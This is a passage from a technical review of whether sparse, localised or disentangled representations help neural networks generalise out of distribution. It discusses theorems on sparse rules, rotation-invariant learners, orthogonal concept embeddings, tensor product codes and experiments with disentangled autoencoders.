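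This condition is easier to meet when each hidden variable has fewer parents. Ten yes-or-no attributes of a scene can be combined in 1,024 ways. If each hidden variable depends on only two attributes, six well-chosen scenes can show every pair of attributes in all four of its settings. If one variable depends on all ten, the training data must include all 1,024 combinations. The theorem helps only a learner that has recovered the hierarchy, and Kong and colleagues prove that this recovery is possible under further conditions.

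### Few directions instead of few features

Whether a real photograph shows a dog depends on thousands of pixels, so a rule for dogs isn't sparse in the pixels. It becomes sparse if an earlier layer of the network has a unit for dogs and we apply the theorem with that layer's units as the features. This seems to make a localised code necessary again, since the same rule would use every unit if the code were rotated.

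Aaronson and colleagues avoid this with the subspace juntas mentioned earlier. Such a rule has the form

f(x) = g(Wx)

where W is a matrix with k rows and n columns. The rule may use all n features, but only through k weighted sums of them. For example, "the average brightness is above one half" uses every pixel but only one direction in the space of pictures.

The guarantee also holds, with nearly the same proof, when A is instead the subspace spanned by the directions that f and h use. The test inputs must have the same distribution as the training inputs when projected onto A, but their components perpendicular to A can change. For a rule about average brightness, for example, one pixel can get brighter and another darker by the same amount.

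So this guarantee doesn't require localised features, but it takes more data, because the learner has to search through infinitely many directions rather than finitely many sets of k features. Aaronson and colleagues give an extreme example in which no finite amount of data can guarantee generalisation. Let g(z) be 1 if the whole-number part of z is odd and 0 otherwise. Since g is a single fixed function, its VC dimension is 0. But if the learner can choose the direction w in g(w·x), the VC dimension is infinite for inputs with at least two features. This is because g switches between 0 and 1 so often that, for arbitrarily many suitably placed points, the learner can fit any set of labels by choosing the right w.

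More ordinary rules avoid this problem. If g combines t polynomial thresholds of degree at most ℓ in a fixed way, the VC dimension is at most

2(kn + t·B) log(12t(ℓ + 1))

where B is the number of ways to choose ℓ items from k + ℓ. This covers classifiers built from networks with ReLU units. The bound grows in proportion to n, and no better growth is possible in general, because even linear rules through the origin, which use a single direction, have a VC dimension of n.

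For linear rules that use at most ten features, V is 11, so the explicit bound is 4 × 11 + 10 × 10 × ln n. Linear rules with no limit on the number of features have a VC dimension of n + 1.

| Number of features (n) | At most 10 features used (upper bound) | No limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 711 | 701 | 712 |
| 100,000 | 1,195 | 100,001 |

With 711 features, restricting the rule to ten gains almost nothing, and below about 700 the bound is no better than the figure for unrestricted rules. With 100,000 features, the bound is about 84 times smaller than that figure, and the number of examples that guarantees a given accuracy shrinks in the same proportion. The true saving may begin with fewer features, since 701 is only an upper bound. These figures cover the number of examples, not computing time. Aaronson and colleagues leave open how an algorithm would find the relevant subspace.

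### Predicting incomes in Texas

Aaronson and colleagues also tested sparsity on census data from 2024, predicting whether an adult earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained on 81,451 people in California and tested on 58,797 people in Texas. Giving each category its own column turned 29 features, such as age, occupation and education, into 711 columns.

The model was logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the columns into a probability. It had an L1 penalty, as in the lasso, and a stronger penalty sets more weights to exactly zero. They tried 17 penalty strengths, each on five random splits of the Californian data. Accuracy here means balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for people above and below the threshold.

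| Columns used | Held-out Californians | Texans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.825 | 0.817 |
| 42 | 0.863 | 0.854 |
| 102 | 0.875 | 0.868 |
| 311 | 0.877 | 0.865 |
| 604 | 0.877 | 0.854 |
| 672 | 0.877 | 0.829 |
| 702 | 0.876 | 0.773 |

Accuracy in Texas peaked at 0.868 with about 102 columns and fell to 0.773 with about 702. Accuracy on held-out Californians was nearly the same in both cases, so testing on them hardly revealed the drop. At around 100 columns, the models also began to use columns whose values were distributed very differently in the two states.

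Aaronson and colleagues call this an association between sparsity and OOD performance. They compared the columns one at a time, but the theorem concerns the joint distribution of the relevant features, and nobody knows which features the correct rule uses. The version of the theorem that allows for imperfect rules is also too loose to explain the result. When the relevant features don't shift, it bounds the test error by opt + λ + ε, where opt is the lowest training error of any k-sparse rule and λ is the lowest sum of training and test error that any single k-sparse rule achieves. If the best rule were wrong about 12% of Californians and 13% of Texans, the bound would be 37% plus ε.

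Larger weights could also explain the drop, because weakening the penalty lets the weights grow as well as adding columns. Between the two weakest penalties, accuracy in Texas fell from 0.790 to 0.773 while the number of columns went only from 701 to 702, so the number of columns can't account for that part of the fall. Data preparation may also have contributed. Aaronson and colleagues dropped categories that occurred only in Texas, so a Texan in such a category has a zero in every column for that feature, which is true of no Californian. A model with large weights could predict poorly for these Texans. Repeating the test with an L2 penalty, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero, would help separate the effect of few columns from that of small weights.

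Other tests on tabular data suggest the opposite. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. For each task, they selected the features that causally influence the outcome. In every case, models that used all the features were more accurate than models restricted to the causal ones, both in the original domain and in new domains. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replied that it is unsurprising that the non-causal features helped, because many of them were stable across domains. It added that the relationship between several of the causal features and the outcome had shifted.

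These results don't contradict the Texas test, because selecting causal features is a different procedure from applying an L1 penalty. But they are evidence against a general rule that fewer features are safer. Discarding a stable, informative feature lowers accuracy everywhere, though keeping an unstable one can lower it sharply after a shift.

### The price of ignoring the axes

The theorem gives an upper limit on how much data a sparse learner needs. There are also lower limits for *rotation-invariant* learners, which take no account of which directions are the axes. Their predictions stay the same if all inputs, in training and testing, are rotated in the same way. Ridge regression is rotation-invariant, as the earlier example with four rotated codes showed. So is plain gradient descent on a fully connected network, in which every first-layer unit receives every input, if the starting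 weights are Gaussian.

In *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, Ng (2004) proved that every rotation-invariant learner needs a lot of data for some very simple task. The answer depends only on whether one feature, x₁, exceeds a threshold, but the learner needs a number of examples proportional to at least n/ε, where n is the number of features and ε is the error allowed. Ng also proved that for logistic regression with an L1 penalty, the number of examples needs to grow only logarithmically with n when few features matter. In simulations with 100 training examples and up to 1,000 features, only one of them relevant, the error stayed low with the L1 penalty but quickly approached 50%, the same as guessing, with the L2 penalty.

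Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, use a simple example to show where the difficulty comes from. Each input has one nonzero coordinate, which is +1 or −1, and the correct answer is its sign. Once the training set is fixed, a rotation-invariant learner's prediction can depend only on the inner products between the new input and the training inputs. If the new input's nonzero coordinate was never nonzero in training, those products are all zero whichever sign it has, so the learner treats +1 and −1 alike and is wrong on half of such inputs. With 1,000 coordinates and 400 training examples, at least 60% of new inputs are of this kind, so the error is at least 30%.

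But the correct rule in this task is the sign of the sum of all the coordinates, so it is not sparse. A learner that used the same weight for all coordinates would solve the task after one example.

The same is true of their main result. The inputs are 2d independent Gaussian numbers, and the task is to determine whether the first d have a larger sum of squares than the last d. A rotation-invariant learner that can do this task must be equally good at every rotated copy of it. A rotation in d dimensions already has d(d − 1)/2 free angles, and each training label supplies at most one bit, so the number of examples must grow like d². For a two-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position, the number of examples needed doesn't grow with d. Li and colleagues give figures for a related task with numerical answers. If d = 100 and the squared error must be below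 10% of the average squared answer, a rotation-invariant learner needs at least 4,634 examples, while a convolutional network needs at most 100. These results are stronger evidence for local filters and shared weights than for outputs that depend on few inputs.

Adam isn't rotation-invariant, so these limits don't apply to it. But if a fully connected network is trained with Adam from independent and identically distributed starting weights, shuffling the pixels of every picture in the same way doesn't affect how well it learns. Li and colleagues prove that such a learner needs at least d/10 examples to get its error down to 25% on a task with d pixels. The task is to distinguish two neighbouring white pixels from two white pixels with a black one between them. The number of examples a convolutional network needs again doesn't depend on d.

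Rotation-invariant learners can be at a disadvantage even when there are more examples than features. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies logistic regression with n examples and d features, of which s matter. If the training data include the exact probability of each answer, a rotation-invariant learner can recover the correct weights. If the data contain only yes-or-no answers drawn with those probabilities, its excess loss is at least proportional to (d − 1)/n. Gradient descent can do much better if each weight is the product of two trained numbers, wᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. Large weights then grow faster than small ones, and stopping training at the right time gives an excess loss at most proportional to (s log d)/n. Both limits approach zero as n grows, so the advantage is that fewer examples are needed to reach a given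 loss.

Real data can also be easier than these proofs assume. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* compared a rotation-invariant network with one that used such products on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. Both reached 85% accuracy. The rotation-invariant network did worse than the other only when the experimenters doubled the number of inputs by adding random pixels.

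These lower bounds all concern how much data is needed to do well on the training distribution. They bear on OOD generalisation only indirectly, because a rotation-invariant learner can also ignore an irrelevant feature. For example, if x₂ is 0 throughout training, a nonzero weight on x₂ would increase ridge regression's penalty without improving the fit. Ridge regression therefore sets that weight to exactly zero, and its predictions don't change when x₂ becomes 1. The learned rule has the sparse dependence that this shift requires, even though ridge regression doesn't favour rules that use few features.

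### Smooth targets

Training that favours sparsity can also make a network less accurate. In *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of training networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. With small starting weights, each unit's incoming weights change a lot, and training concentrates them on a limited number of directions, roughly proportional to the number of examples. With large starting weights, the incoming weights hardly move and stay spread over all directions. Researchers call this second case *lazy training*. Sparsity here means that the units detect few distinct directions, not that few units are active for any one input.

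The inputs were points on a sphere, and the target varied smoothly in every direction. Each ReLU unit has a kink where it switches on. A sum of a few such units is therefore jagged, while a sum over a continuous spread of them is smooth. Petrini and colleagues derived how quickly the error falls as the number of examples n increases. For a sufficiently smooth target with d input dimensions, it falls as n to the power −β, where

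β = (2(d − 1) + 2)/(d − 1) for lazy training

β = ((d − 1) + 3)/(d − 1) for sparse features

With five input dimensions, β is 2.5 for lazy training and 1.75 for sparse features, so ten times as much data divides the lazy network's error by about 316 and the sparse network's by about 56. Simulations with a constant target in two, three and five dimensions supported the predicted rates. The two rates are the same when the target is rough enough. Sparse features help when the target doesn't vary along some input directions, because the units' weights can rotate away from those directions.

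Fully connected networks that classify images show the same disadvantage. On three standard image datasets, lazy training gave lower test error than feature learning. Petrini and colleagues suspected that the cause was small, smooth deformations of an image. These leave the label unchanged but involve far too many directions for a few units to cover. They measured how much such deformations changed the output, relative to random noise of the same size, and lazy networks were consistently less sensitive.

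These test images came from the training distribution, so the lower error is not evidence about OOD generalisation. The difference in sensitivity suggests that sparse features could also reduce accuracy on deformed images, although Petrini and colleagues did not measure this. The disadvantage depends on the architecture. In modern convolutional networks, learning features improves accuracy and makes the output more stable under deformations, and Petrini and colleagues left open why this happens.

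## What a generalising representation must have, and whether dense codes can have it

The theorems about sparse dependence derive a guarantee from a property of a rule. The opposite approach is to start with a network that generalises and derive what its representation must be like. If this showed that the units must be sparse or localised, that would be the best possible evidence that generalisation requires them, because it would rule out every alternative. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) takes this approach to new combinations of familiar concepts.

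### Readouts that work on every combination

An *encoder* is the part of a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, the picture's *embedding*. Suppose pictures vary in two concepts, the animal (cow or camel) and the ground (grass or sand), which gives four combinations. The encoder is already trained and stays fixed. Gradient descent then trains one linear readout for each concept on some of the combinations, and the readouts face all four. Uselis and colleagues fix in advance which sets of combinations are acceptable for training, and require three things:

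- *Divisibility*: for every combination, some region of the embedding space makes the readouts jointly give that answer.
- *Transferability*: after training on any acceptable set, the readouts are correct on every combination.
- *Stability*: after training on any two acceptable sets, the readouts assign the same probabilities to every input.

Transferability implies divisibility, and divisibility alone sets a minimum size for the embedding. The linear readout for a two-valued concept divides the space with one flat boundary, which is a line when there are two units. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three two-valued concepts have eight combinations, so two units are too few. In general, k concepts need at least k dimensions, however many values each concept has. Linear readouts from a layer of 1,000 units therefore can't be correct for every combination of 1,001 features.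 Superposition allows linear readouts of more features than units only because most combinations of features never occur.

Their main theorem assumes that every concept has two values and that gradient descent trains the linear readouts on the cross-entropy loss, which penalises giving the correct answer a low probability. With k concepts, the acceptable training sets can be either all those with 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations of values, just over half of the total, or all those that consist of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. With ten concepts, each training set has 513 of the 1,024 combinations under the first rule and 11 under the second. With two concepts, both rules give three of the four.

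If the three requirements hold, the embedding of a combination c = (c₁, …, cₖ) is a sum with one vector for each concept,

z(c) = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … + uₖ(cₖ)

and the step from one value of a concept to the other is perpendicular to the corresponding step for every other concept. The converse holds under the same assumptions, so embeddings with this geometry meet all three requirements.

### Why stable transfer forces right angles

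The proof is easiest to follow with cows and camels:

1. When a flat boundary can separate the training examples, gradient descent on this loss approaches the boundary with the widest margin on both sides. The readout's weights then point along the shortest line between the two classes, where a class includes all mixtures of its members.
2. Suppose the training pictures show a cow on grass, a cow on sand and a camel on grass. The only camel must lie exactly on the edge of the margin. On the standard scale, where the two edges score +1 and −1, it scores exactly +1.
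3. Every picture is the only one of its animal in some acceptable training set. By stability, all these sets produce the same readout. So every camel scores +1 and every cow −1, whatever the ground.
4. The shortest line from the camel on grass to the cows might end at a mixture of the two cows. That would shift the ground score towards sand. In the training set where the cow on grass is the only cow, the shortest line from the camels to that cow could only shift the ground score towards grass. But the two lines are the same vector, because the readout is the same, so neither can shift the ground score at all. The line therefore runs from the camel on grass to the cow on grass. The same argument applies on sand, so the step from cow to camel is the same on both grounds, which makes the embedding a sum.
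5. Changing the ground doesn't change the animal score. The ground step is therefore perpendicular to the animal readout's weights, which point along the animal step.

Gradient descent approaches the widest-margin readout only in direction. The weights keep growing, which pushes every probability towards 0 or 1, so the proof compares the readouts at the standard scale instead.

A larger limitation is that only the readouts are retrained. The theorem assumes that the encoder gives a suitable embedding to the camel on sand, and doesn't explain how an encoder trained without any camels on sand would do this. It also constrains only the last layer before the readout, because any earlier nonlinear layers count as part of the encoder.

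### Rotating the embedding

Any rotation preserves sums and right angles. In the middle column below, the animal and the ground each have their own unit. The right-hand column shows the same code rotated by 45 degrees.

| Picture | One unit per concept | Rotated code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cow on grass | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Camel on grass | (2, 0) | (1.4, 1.4) |
| Cow on sand | (0, 2) | (−1.4, 1.4) |
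| Camel on sand | (2, 2) | (0, 2.8) |

In the rotated code, both units change whenever either concept changes. As with ridge regression, the rotation doesn't change the readouts' predictions, so they still meet all three requirements. This shows that compositional generalisation doesn't, in principle, need a localised code. The theorem doesn't limit the number of active units either.

It does support a weaker, related claim. Since the steps for different concepts are perpendicular, the representation can always be rotated so that each two-valued concept has its own axis. A network that meets the requirements must keep its concepts separate, but it can do so in any set of axes.

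### How much depends on stability

If stability is not required, the exact geometry is no longer necessary. Suppose the two sand pictures move half a unit to the right, so that the cow on sand is at (0.5, 2) and the camel on sand is at (2.5, 2). The embedding is still a sum, but the angle between its two steps is now 76 degrees. The widest-margin readouts trained on each of the four sets of three pictures still classify all four pictures correctly. Only stability fails, because the boundary between cows and camels depends on which picture is missing from training. It is the vertical line at 1.5 if the camel on grass is missing, and the vertical line at 1 if the cow on sand is missing. The first readout would classify a new picture between these lines as a cow and the second as a camel.

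A larger shift does cause mistakes. If the sand pictures move 1.5 units to the right, the angle falls to 53 degrees. A readout trained without the camel on grass then puts its boundary at 2.5. The camel on grass is at 2, so the readout labels it a cow.

In this example, correct transfer requires the steps to be only roughly perpendicular, while identical probabilities require an exact right angle. Correct transfer doesn't require exact sums either, because moving one corner of the original square very slightly breaks the sum without causing errors. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation. They also construct embeddings from which linear readouts can identify every concept perfectly, even though a sum of concept vectors accounts for as little as 32% of the variance.

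### Embeddings of trained vision models

They then measured the geometry of existing encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. The test images came from three datasets with known concepts, such as PUG-Animal, which shows 68 computer-generated animals against 64 backgrounds in three sizes and three textures. To estimate the vector for one value of a concept, they averaged the embeddings of all images with that value. They then calculated the share of the variation in the embeddings that sums of these vectors explained. For this calculation, they kept only the directions that the readouts use and rescaled them so that no single direction could dominate.

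| Measure | Trained encoders | Untrained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance explained by sums (R²) | 0.4–0.6 | 0.12–0.42 |
| Similarity of directions within a concept | 0.53–0.55 | not given |
| Similarity of directions between concepts | 0.09–0.12 | 0.32 |

Similarity here is the average absolute cosine, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for parallel ones. The values near 0.1 are less impressive than they look, because several of these encoders have 768-dimensional embeddings, where two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. The trained encoders' concept directions are much closer to perpendicular than an untrained network's, but less so than random directions. The sums also leave about half of the variance unexplained.

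In all three datasets, encoders whose embeddings were closer to sums, as measured by R², had higher accuracy on unseen combinations when readouts were trained on 10% of the combinations. The correlation persisted when the training share varied between 0.1% and 99.9%. But nobody changed an encoder's R² while holding everything else constant, so better training could have raised R² and accuracy independently. In a separate simulation, Uselis and colleagues optimised embeddings directly for classification, without requiring generalisation, and R² still reached 0.7 or more in most settings. Finding sums in a network is therefore weak evidence that it handles new combinations.

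### Causal knowledge without a prescribed layout

Besides new combinations, an agent may face changes in the process that generates the data. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision. Its payoff depends on that decision and on variables that the decision doesn't affect. Someone can intervene on those variables, for instance by fixing the value of one, and the agent knows which intervention has happened. If the agent decides optimally under every such intervention and every random mixture of them, then for almost all decision problems of this kind, its decisions determine the true causal model (the graph of causes and the probabilities) for all variables that influence the payoff.

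In the earlier example, infection causes fever in 90% of cases. Suppose an agent bets on whether a patient has a fever. Someone infects every patient and prevents fever in a fraction q of them, so the chance of fever is 0.9(1 − q). An optimal agent switches its bet when this chance falls to one half, at q = 4/9. An observer who doesn't know the 90% figure can calculate it from the value of q at the switch, as 0.5/(1 − 4/9) = 0.9. Repeating this with other interventions reveals the other probabilities and which variables affect which.

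The observer infers the causal model from the agent's decisions alone. A network and a rotated copy of it make the same decisions, so the observer infers the same model from both. The theorem therefore constrains what the agent knows, but not how its units store that knowledge.

It doesn't require the causal graph to be sparse either. If every variable in the world depended on many others, an optimal agent's decisions would reveal all those links, so sparse dependence follows only if the world is sparse. For an agent that falls slightly short of the best payoff, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the graph may omit weak links. The set of interventions is also very large, so a network that handles beaches but not snow needn't have learned the full causal model.

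Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extended the argument to agents that pursue sequences of goals and whose actions do change their surroundings. Such an agent's choices reveal the probability P that an action in one state leads to another state, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the number of consecutive goals the agent can handle and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For P = ½, n = 51 and no avoidable failures, the error is at most 0.1. The proof applies to any architecture and any training method. For agents that care only about the immediate result of an action, even optimal choices reveal nothing useful about P.

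### Exact mechanisms

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Exactness at Inference* that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data. They consider a fitted approximation insufficient, however accurate it is on the training data.

Their argument is most convincing for values outside the trained range. A network of ReLU units computes a function made of straight pieces, so its output continues in a straight line beyond the last bend. Rocha and colleagues trained a network with ten units on y = x² for x between −1 and 4, and its largest error in that range was 0.27. If its output left the training range at the correct height and slope and continued in a straight line, it would predict 64 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. More data between −1 and 4 would improve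 the positions of the bends, but the output beyond them would still follow a straight line.

Other shifts don't require an exact rule. The theorem by Aaronson and colleagues shows that an approximate rule can stay as accurate as before when only irrelevant features change.

Rocha and colleagues also say that their criterion applies "independent of how the representation is realized". A system that calculates exact probabilities by adding and multiplying arrays of continuous numbers meets it, but a fitted network that gives hard yes-or-no answers does not. So even this demand, the strictest of the three, is about what a network computes, not whether its code is sparse, localised or dense.

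### Binding names to roles in a dense code

A theorem that permits dense codes doesn't explain how to build a useful one. Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge was to represent "John loves Mary" with parts that can be recombined, while keeping it distinct from "Mary loves John". Adding the words' vectors fails because word order doesn't affect the sum. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) uses a solution that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, the *tensor product representation*. It multiplies each number in a name's vector by each number in the vector for its role, then adds together the resulting grids of numbers for all the names.

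Let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1), and let the roles be lover = (0.6, 0.8) and loved = (0.8, −0.6). Then

John as lover = (0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6)

Mary as loved = (2.4, −1.8, 0.8, −0.6)

John loves Mary = (3, −1, 2, 1)

Swapping the names gives a different code, (2.6, 1.8, 2.2, −0.4). All four units are active in both cases, and each one depends on both names. But a fixed linear readout recovers the lover. It weights the first two units by 0.6 and 0.8, and does the same with the last two:

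0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1

0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2

The result is (1, 2), which is John. The weights depend only on the role, so the same readout works for a name that has never appeared in the lover role. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that suitable weights exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others.

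This code also has the geometry that Uselis and colleagues derived, because it is a sum of one vector per role and the vectors for different roles are perpendicular. The inner product of two of these tensor products equals the inner product of their name vectors times that of their role vectors. The role vectors for lover and loved are perpendicular, so the result is zero for any pair of names. Changing the lover therefore moves the code at right angles to the direction it moves when the loved one changes.

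Fodor and Pylyshyn's harder case, in which John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally at the same time, requires a further role for each belief. This multiplies the number of units a tensor product needs. If names have 100 numbers and roles have 20, it needs 2,000 units with one level of roles and 40,000 with two.

*Vector-symbolic architectures* avoid the growth by compressing the product back to a fixed size. One of them multiplies two dense vectors unit by unit. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2020), in *Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations*, proved that binding of this kind is mathematically equivalent to taking the tensor product of sparse vectors. The core of the argument takes one line of algebra. Suppose the dense vectors x and y are linear mixtures of sparse vectors a and b, so that xᵢ = Σⱼ Φᵢⱼaⱼ and yᵢ = Σₖ Ψᵢₖbₖ. Then

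xᵢyᵢ = Σⱼₖ Φᵢⱼ Ψᵢₖ aⱼbₖ

and each dense unit is a weighted sum of the products aⱼbₖ, which are the units of the sparse tensor product. If few of those products are nonzero and there are enough dense units, standard methods can recover them all. The dense and the sparse code then hold the same information, and sparsity reappears as a limit on how many bindings a dense vector of a given size can store. McCoy and colleagues add that all the major vector-symbolic architectures are linear transformations of tensor products.

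### Symbolic structure in trained networks

Engineers can build such codes by hand, but McCoy and colleagues looked for them in networks that nobody had designed that way. Their method, DISCOVER, fits the formula

W(filler₁ ⊗ role₁ + filler₂ ⊗ role₂ + …) + b

to a network's vectors, where ⊗ is the tensor product, the fillers are items such as letters or words, and W and b are a fitted matrix and vector. They then replace the network's own vectors with the fitted ones and check whether its output is still correct.

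They first trained four kinds of network to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the substituted vectors gave entirely correct outputs for an average of at least 97.3% of test lists in each of the 12 combinations of network and task. Giving all letters the same role, which discards their order, worked poorly, so the formula isn't flexible enough to work with every choice of roles. Roles based on the neighbouring letters also did worse than positions, even though there were 729 such roles and only 21 positions.

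The same approach worked on GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's vectors for each problem's text at every layer, in six tasks involving arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. Average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original model's on every task.

They also edited parts of a representation. When the model was working on −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the fitted vectors for 3 in its role and added those for 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time, and the average over 31 types of edit was 90.3%. Each edit changes every number in the vectors involved, so changing how the model represents one part of its input doesn't require finding a unit dedicated to that part. The information may still be unevenly spread, since an edit could be large in a few units and tiny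 in the rest.

Replacing a word worked almost as well when the edit was limited to the vectors at that word's own position. Moving a word to a different role worked much less well with this limit, which suggests that information about structure is spread across the vectors of many words.

None of these experiments tests whether the networks themselves generalise to new combinations. McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs, such as the letter C in third place, when fitting DISCOVER, and in nearly all cases the fitted formula still predicted the networks' vectors for those pairs better than chance. But the networks had seen those pairs in training, so the results show that they represent familiar combinations systematically.

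A systematic code, such as a tensor-product code, isn't sufficient for compositional generalisation, nor is a localised code necessary for it. In an experiment by Kim and Linzen, cited by McCoy and colleagues, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made errors when it appeared as the object. This may be because training produces systematic vectors only for the combinations it covers. For example, a model that stores a separate vector for each word may learn a vector for "queen" that is close to "king" minus "man" plus "woman", but training wouldn't have moved the vector there if the text had never contained "queen".

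### Neurons with mixed responses

Brains also have dense codes whose readouts transfer. Many neurons in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex have *mixed selectivity*, meaning they respond to combinations of variables. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, recorded from these areas while monkeys responded to pictures. The correct response and the expected reward depended on the picture and on a hidden context that switched from time to time. The researchers trained a linear readout to identify a variable, such as the context, under some conditions and tested it under others. This is much like the transferability test, but with populations of neurons. Readouts for several variables transferred, without each variable needing its own neurons.

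The same recordings also let linear readouts separate the conditions in many other, arbitrary ways. An exact sum of concept vectors would prevent some of these separations. For example, no linear readout of such a sum could separate the cow on grass and the camel on sand from the other two pictures, for the same reason that no weighted sum of letters could pick out "wig" and "leg". A code that deviates somewhat from an exact sum can allow both kinds of readout. The variance that sums leave unexplained in vision models may therefore be partly useful, although nobody has shown that it serves this purpose.

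## Experiments on codes with one factor per unit

Dense codes can in principle generalise to new combinations, but localised codes might make this easier. Most tests of this idea use *disentangled representations*, learned codes in which different units track different factors behind the data, such as an object's shape, size and position. Researchers usually obtain them by training a *variational autoencoder* (VAE). Its encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, often ten, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that list. A variant called the β-VAE penalises the information in the list more strongly, which tends to put each factor in its own unit.

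*Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) argued that a model that captures the separate factors should be able to recombine them in ways it has never seen. *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) seemed to confirm this. It removed images such as thick 7s and narrow 0s from a set of handwritten digits and retrained a disentangled model on the rest. The model could still rebuild the missing kinds of digit, but the paper didn't test a less disentangled model, which might have done just as well.

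### Squares on the right-hand side

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) made that comparison in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*. One of their datasets shows simple shapes that vary in five factors: shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. For the easiest test, they split the range of each factor into three, which gives 243 combinations, and left one combination out of training. For a harder test, they left out every square in the right half of the image but kept squares on the left and other shapes on the right. The hardest test left out everything in the right half, so it tested values outside the trained range rather than new combinations.

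They trained six VAEs that differed widely in disentanglement, and a decoder that received the true factors directly, which are a perfectly disentangled code. All passed the easiest test and failed the other two. When asked for a square on the right, the less disentangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones drew a different shape that had appeared there in training. Results on a second dataset, of coloured three-dimensional scenes, were similar.

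A network can pass the easiest test without recombining factors, because the training set still contained images very similar to the missing ones. Montero and colleagues also tried a task that calls for separate factors, in which the network had to change one property of an image, such as its shape, to match a second image. The network learned the task, and its disentanglement scores were between 0.71 and 0.96. But in the harder test its error (negative log-likelihood) was 346 on new combinations, compared with 50 in training.

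*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021), a broader comparison of 17 learning approaches, had mixed results, though *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) cites it as further evidence against the hypothesis. Among models trained for disentanglement, those with higher disentanglement scores tended to do better on the prediction task, with a correlation of 0.63. As a group, however, the disentanglement models did worse out of distribution than ordinary supervised networks.

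Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, found that giving each factor its own unit did not improve generalisation. They trained VAEs on 10% of the possible combinations of factors, fitted linear readouts to 500 labelled images, and tested the readouts on new combinations. Raising β, the weight on the penalty that encourages disentanglement, increased the disentanglement scores but made generalisation worse, and in most cases having no penalty worked best. Readouts from the layers just before or after the disentangled units also worked better than readouts from the units themselves.

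A stronger penalty separates the factors but also makes the code discard information. The decline that Xu and colleagues found could therefore come from the lost information. Similarly, the positive correlation could arise because disentangled codes happen to be more informative. Isolating the effect of disentanglement requires comparing codes that are equally informative.

### A robot finger and 11,520 policies

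In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) trained 240 VAEs on images of a simulated robot finger and a cube in one of eight colours. They then froze the encoders and used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by rewarding success, to train 11,520 *policies*, networks that choose the finger's movements. Some policies had to touch the cube and others to push it to a target. The policies saw only four colours in training. The tests used colours that only the encoder had seen, colours new to both networks, a sphere in place of the cube, and a real robot.

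The cube's colour doesn't affect where the finger should go, so these tests mostly involve changing an irrelevant feature. In the touching task, disentanglement had a weak positive correlation with success on colours the encoder had been trained on, and none on colours it hadn't. The weak correlation disappeared when Träuble and colleagues adjusted for how accurately a small network could recover the true factors from each code.

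Another test better predicted which codes would lead to policies that generalised well. It trains a small network to read the factors from the code for some colours, then measures the network's errors on other colours. The test takes about a thousandth of the computing time needed to train a touching policy. Selecting encoders with it produced policies that worked on the real robot without further training. Of 50 such policies, about 80% brought the finger within 5 cm of a green or blue cube.

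The policies were ordinary networks, which may have had no reason to take advantage of a localised code, so Träuble and colleagues repeated all the training with an L1 penalty on the policy's first layer. Like the lasso, this penalty makes the choice of axes matter. It improved generalisation overall, but the improvement was not clearly related to how disentangled the representation was. The result supports making policies depend on few inputs more than it supports giving each factor its own unit.

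According to *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023), encoders were typically unreliable on images from outside their own training distribution, however disentangled their codes were. Giving position its own unit doesn't help if the encoder gets a yellow cube's position wrong. Encoder errors can't explain why Montero and colleagues' decoder failed, because it received the correct factors.

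### How later layers remix the factors

In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) studied this failure in a very simple task. A network receives two coordinates, x and y, and must draw an image of N by N pixels with one blurred dot at that position. Separate units carry x and y, so the input is perfectly disentangled. The training set includes every value of x and every value of y, but leaves out the combinations that put the dot in a central square.

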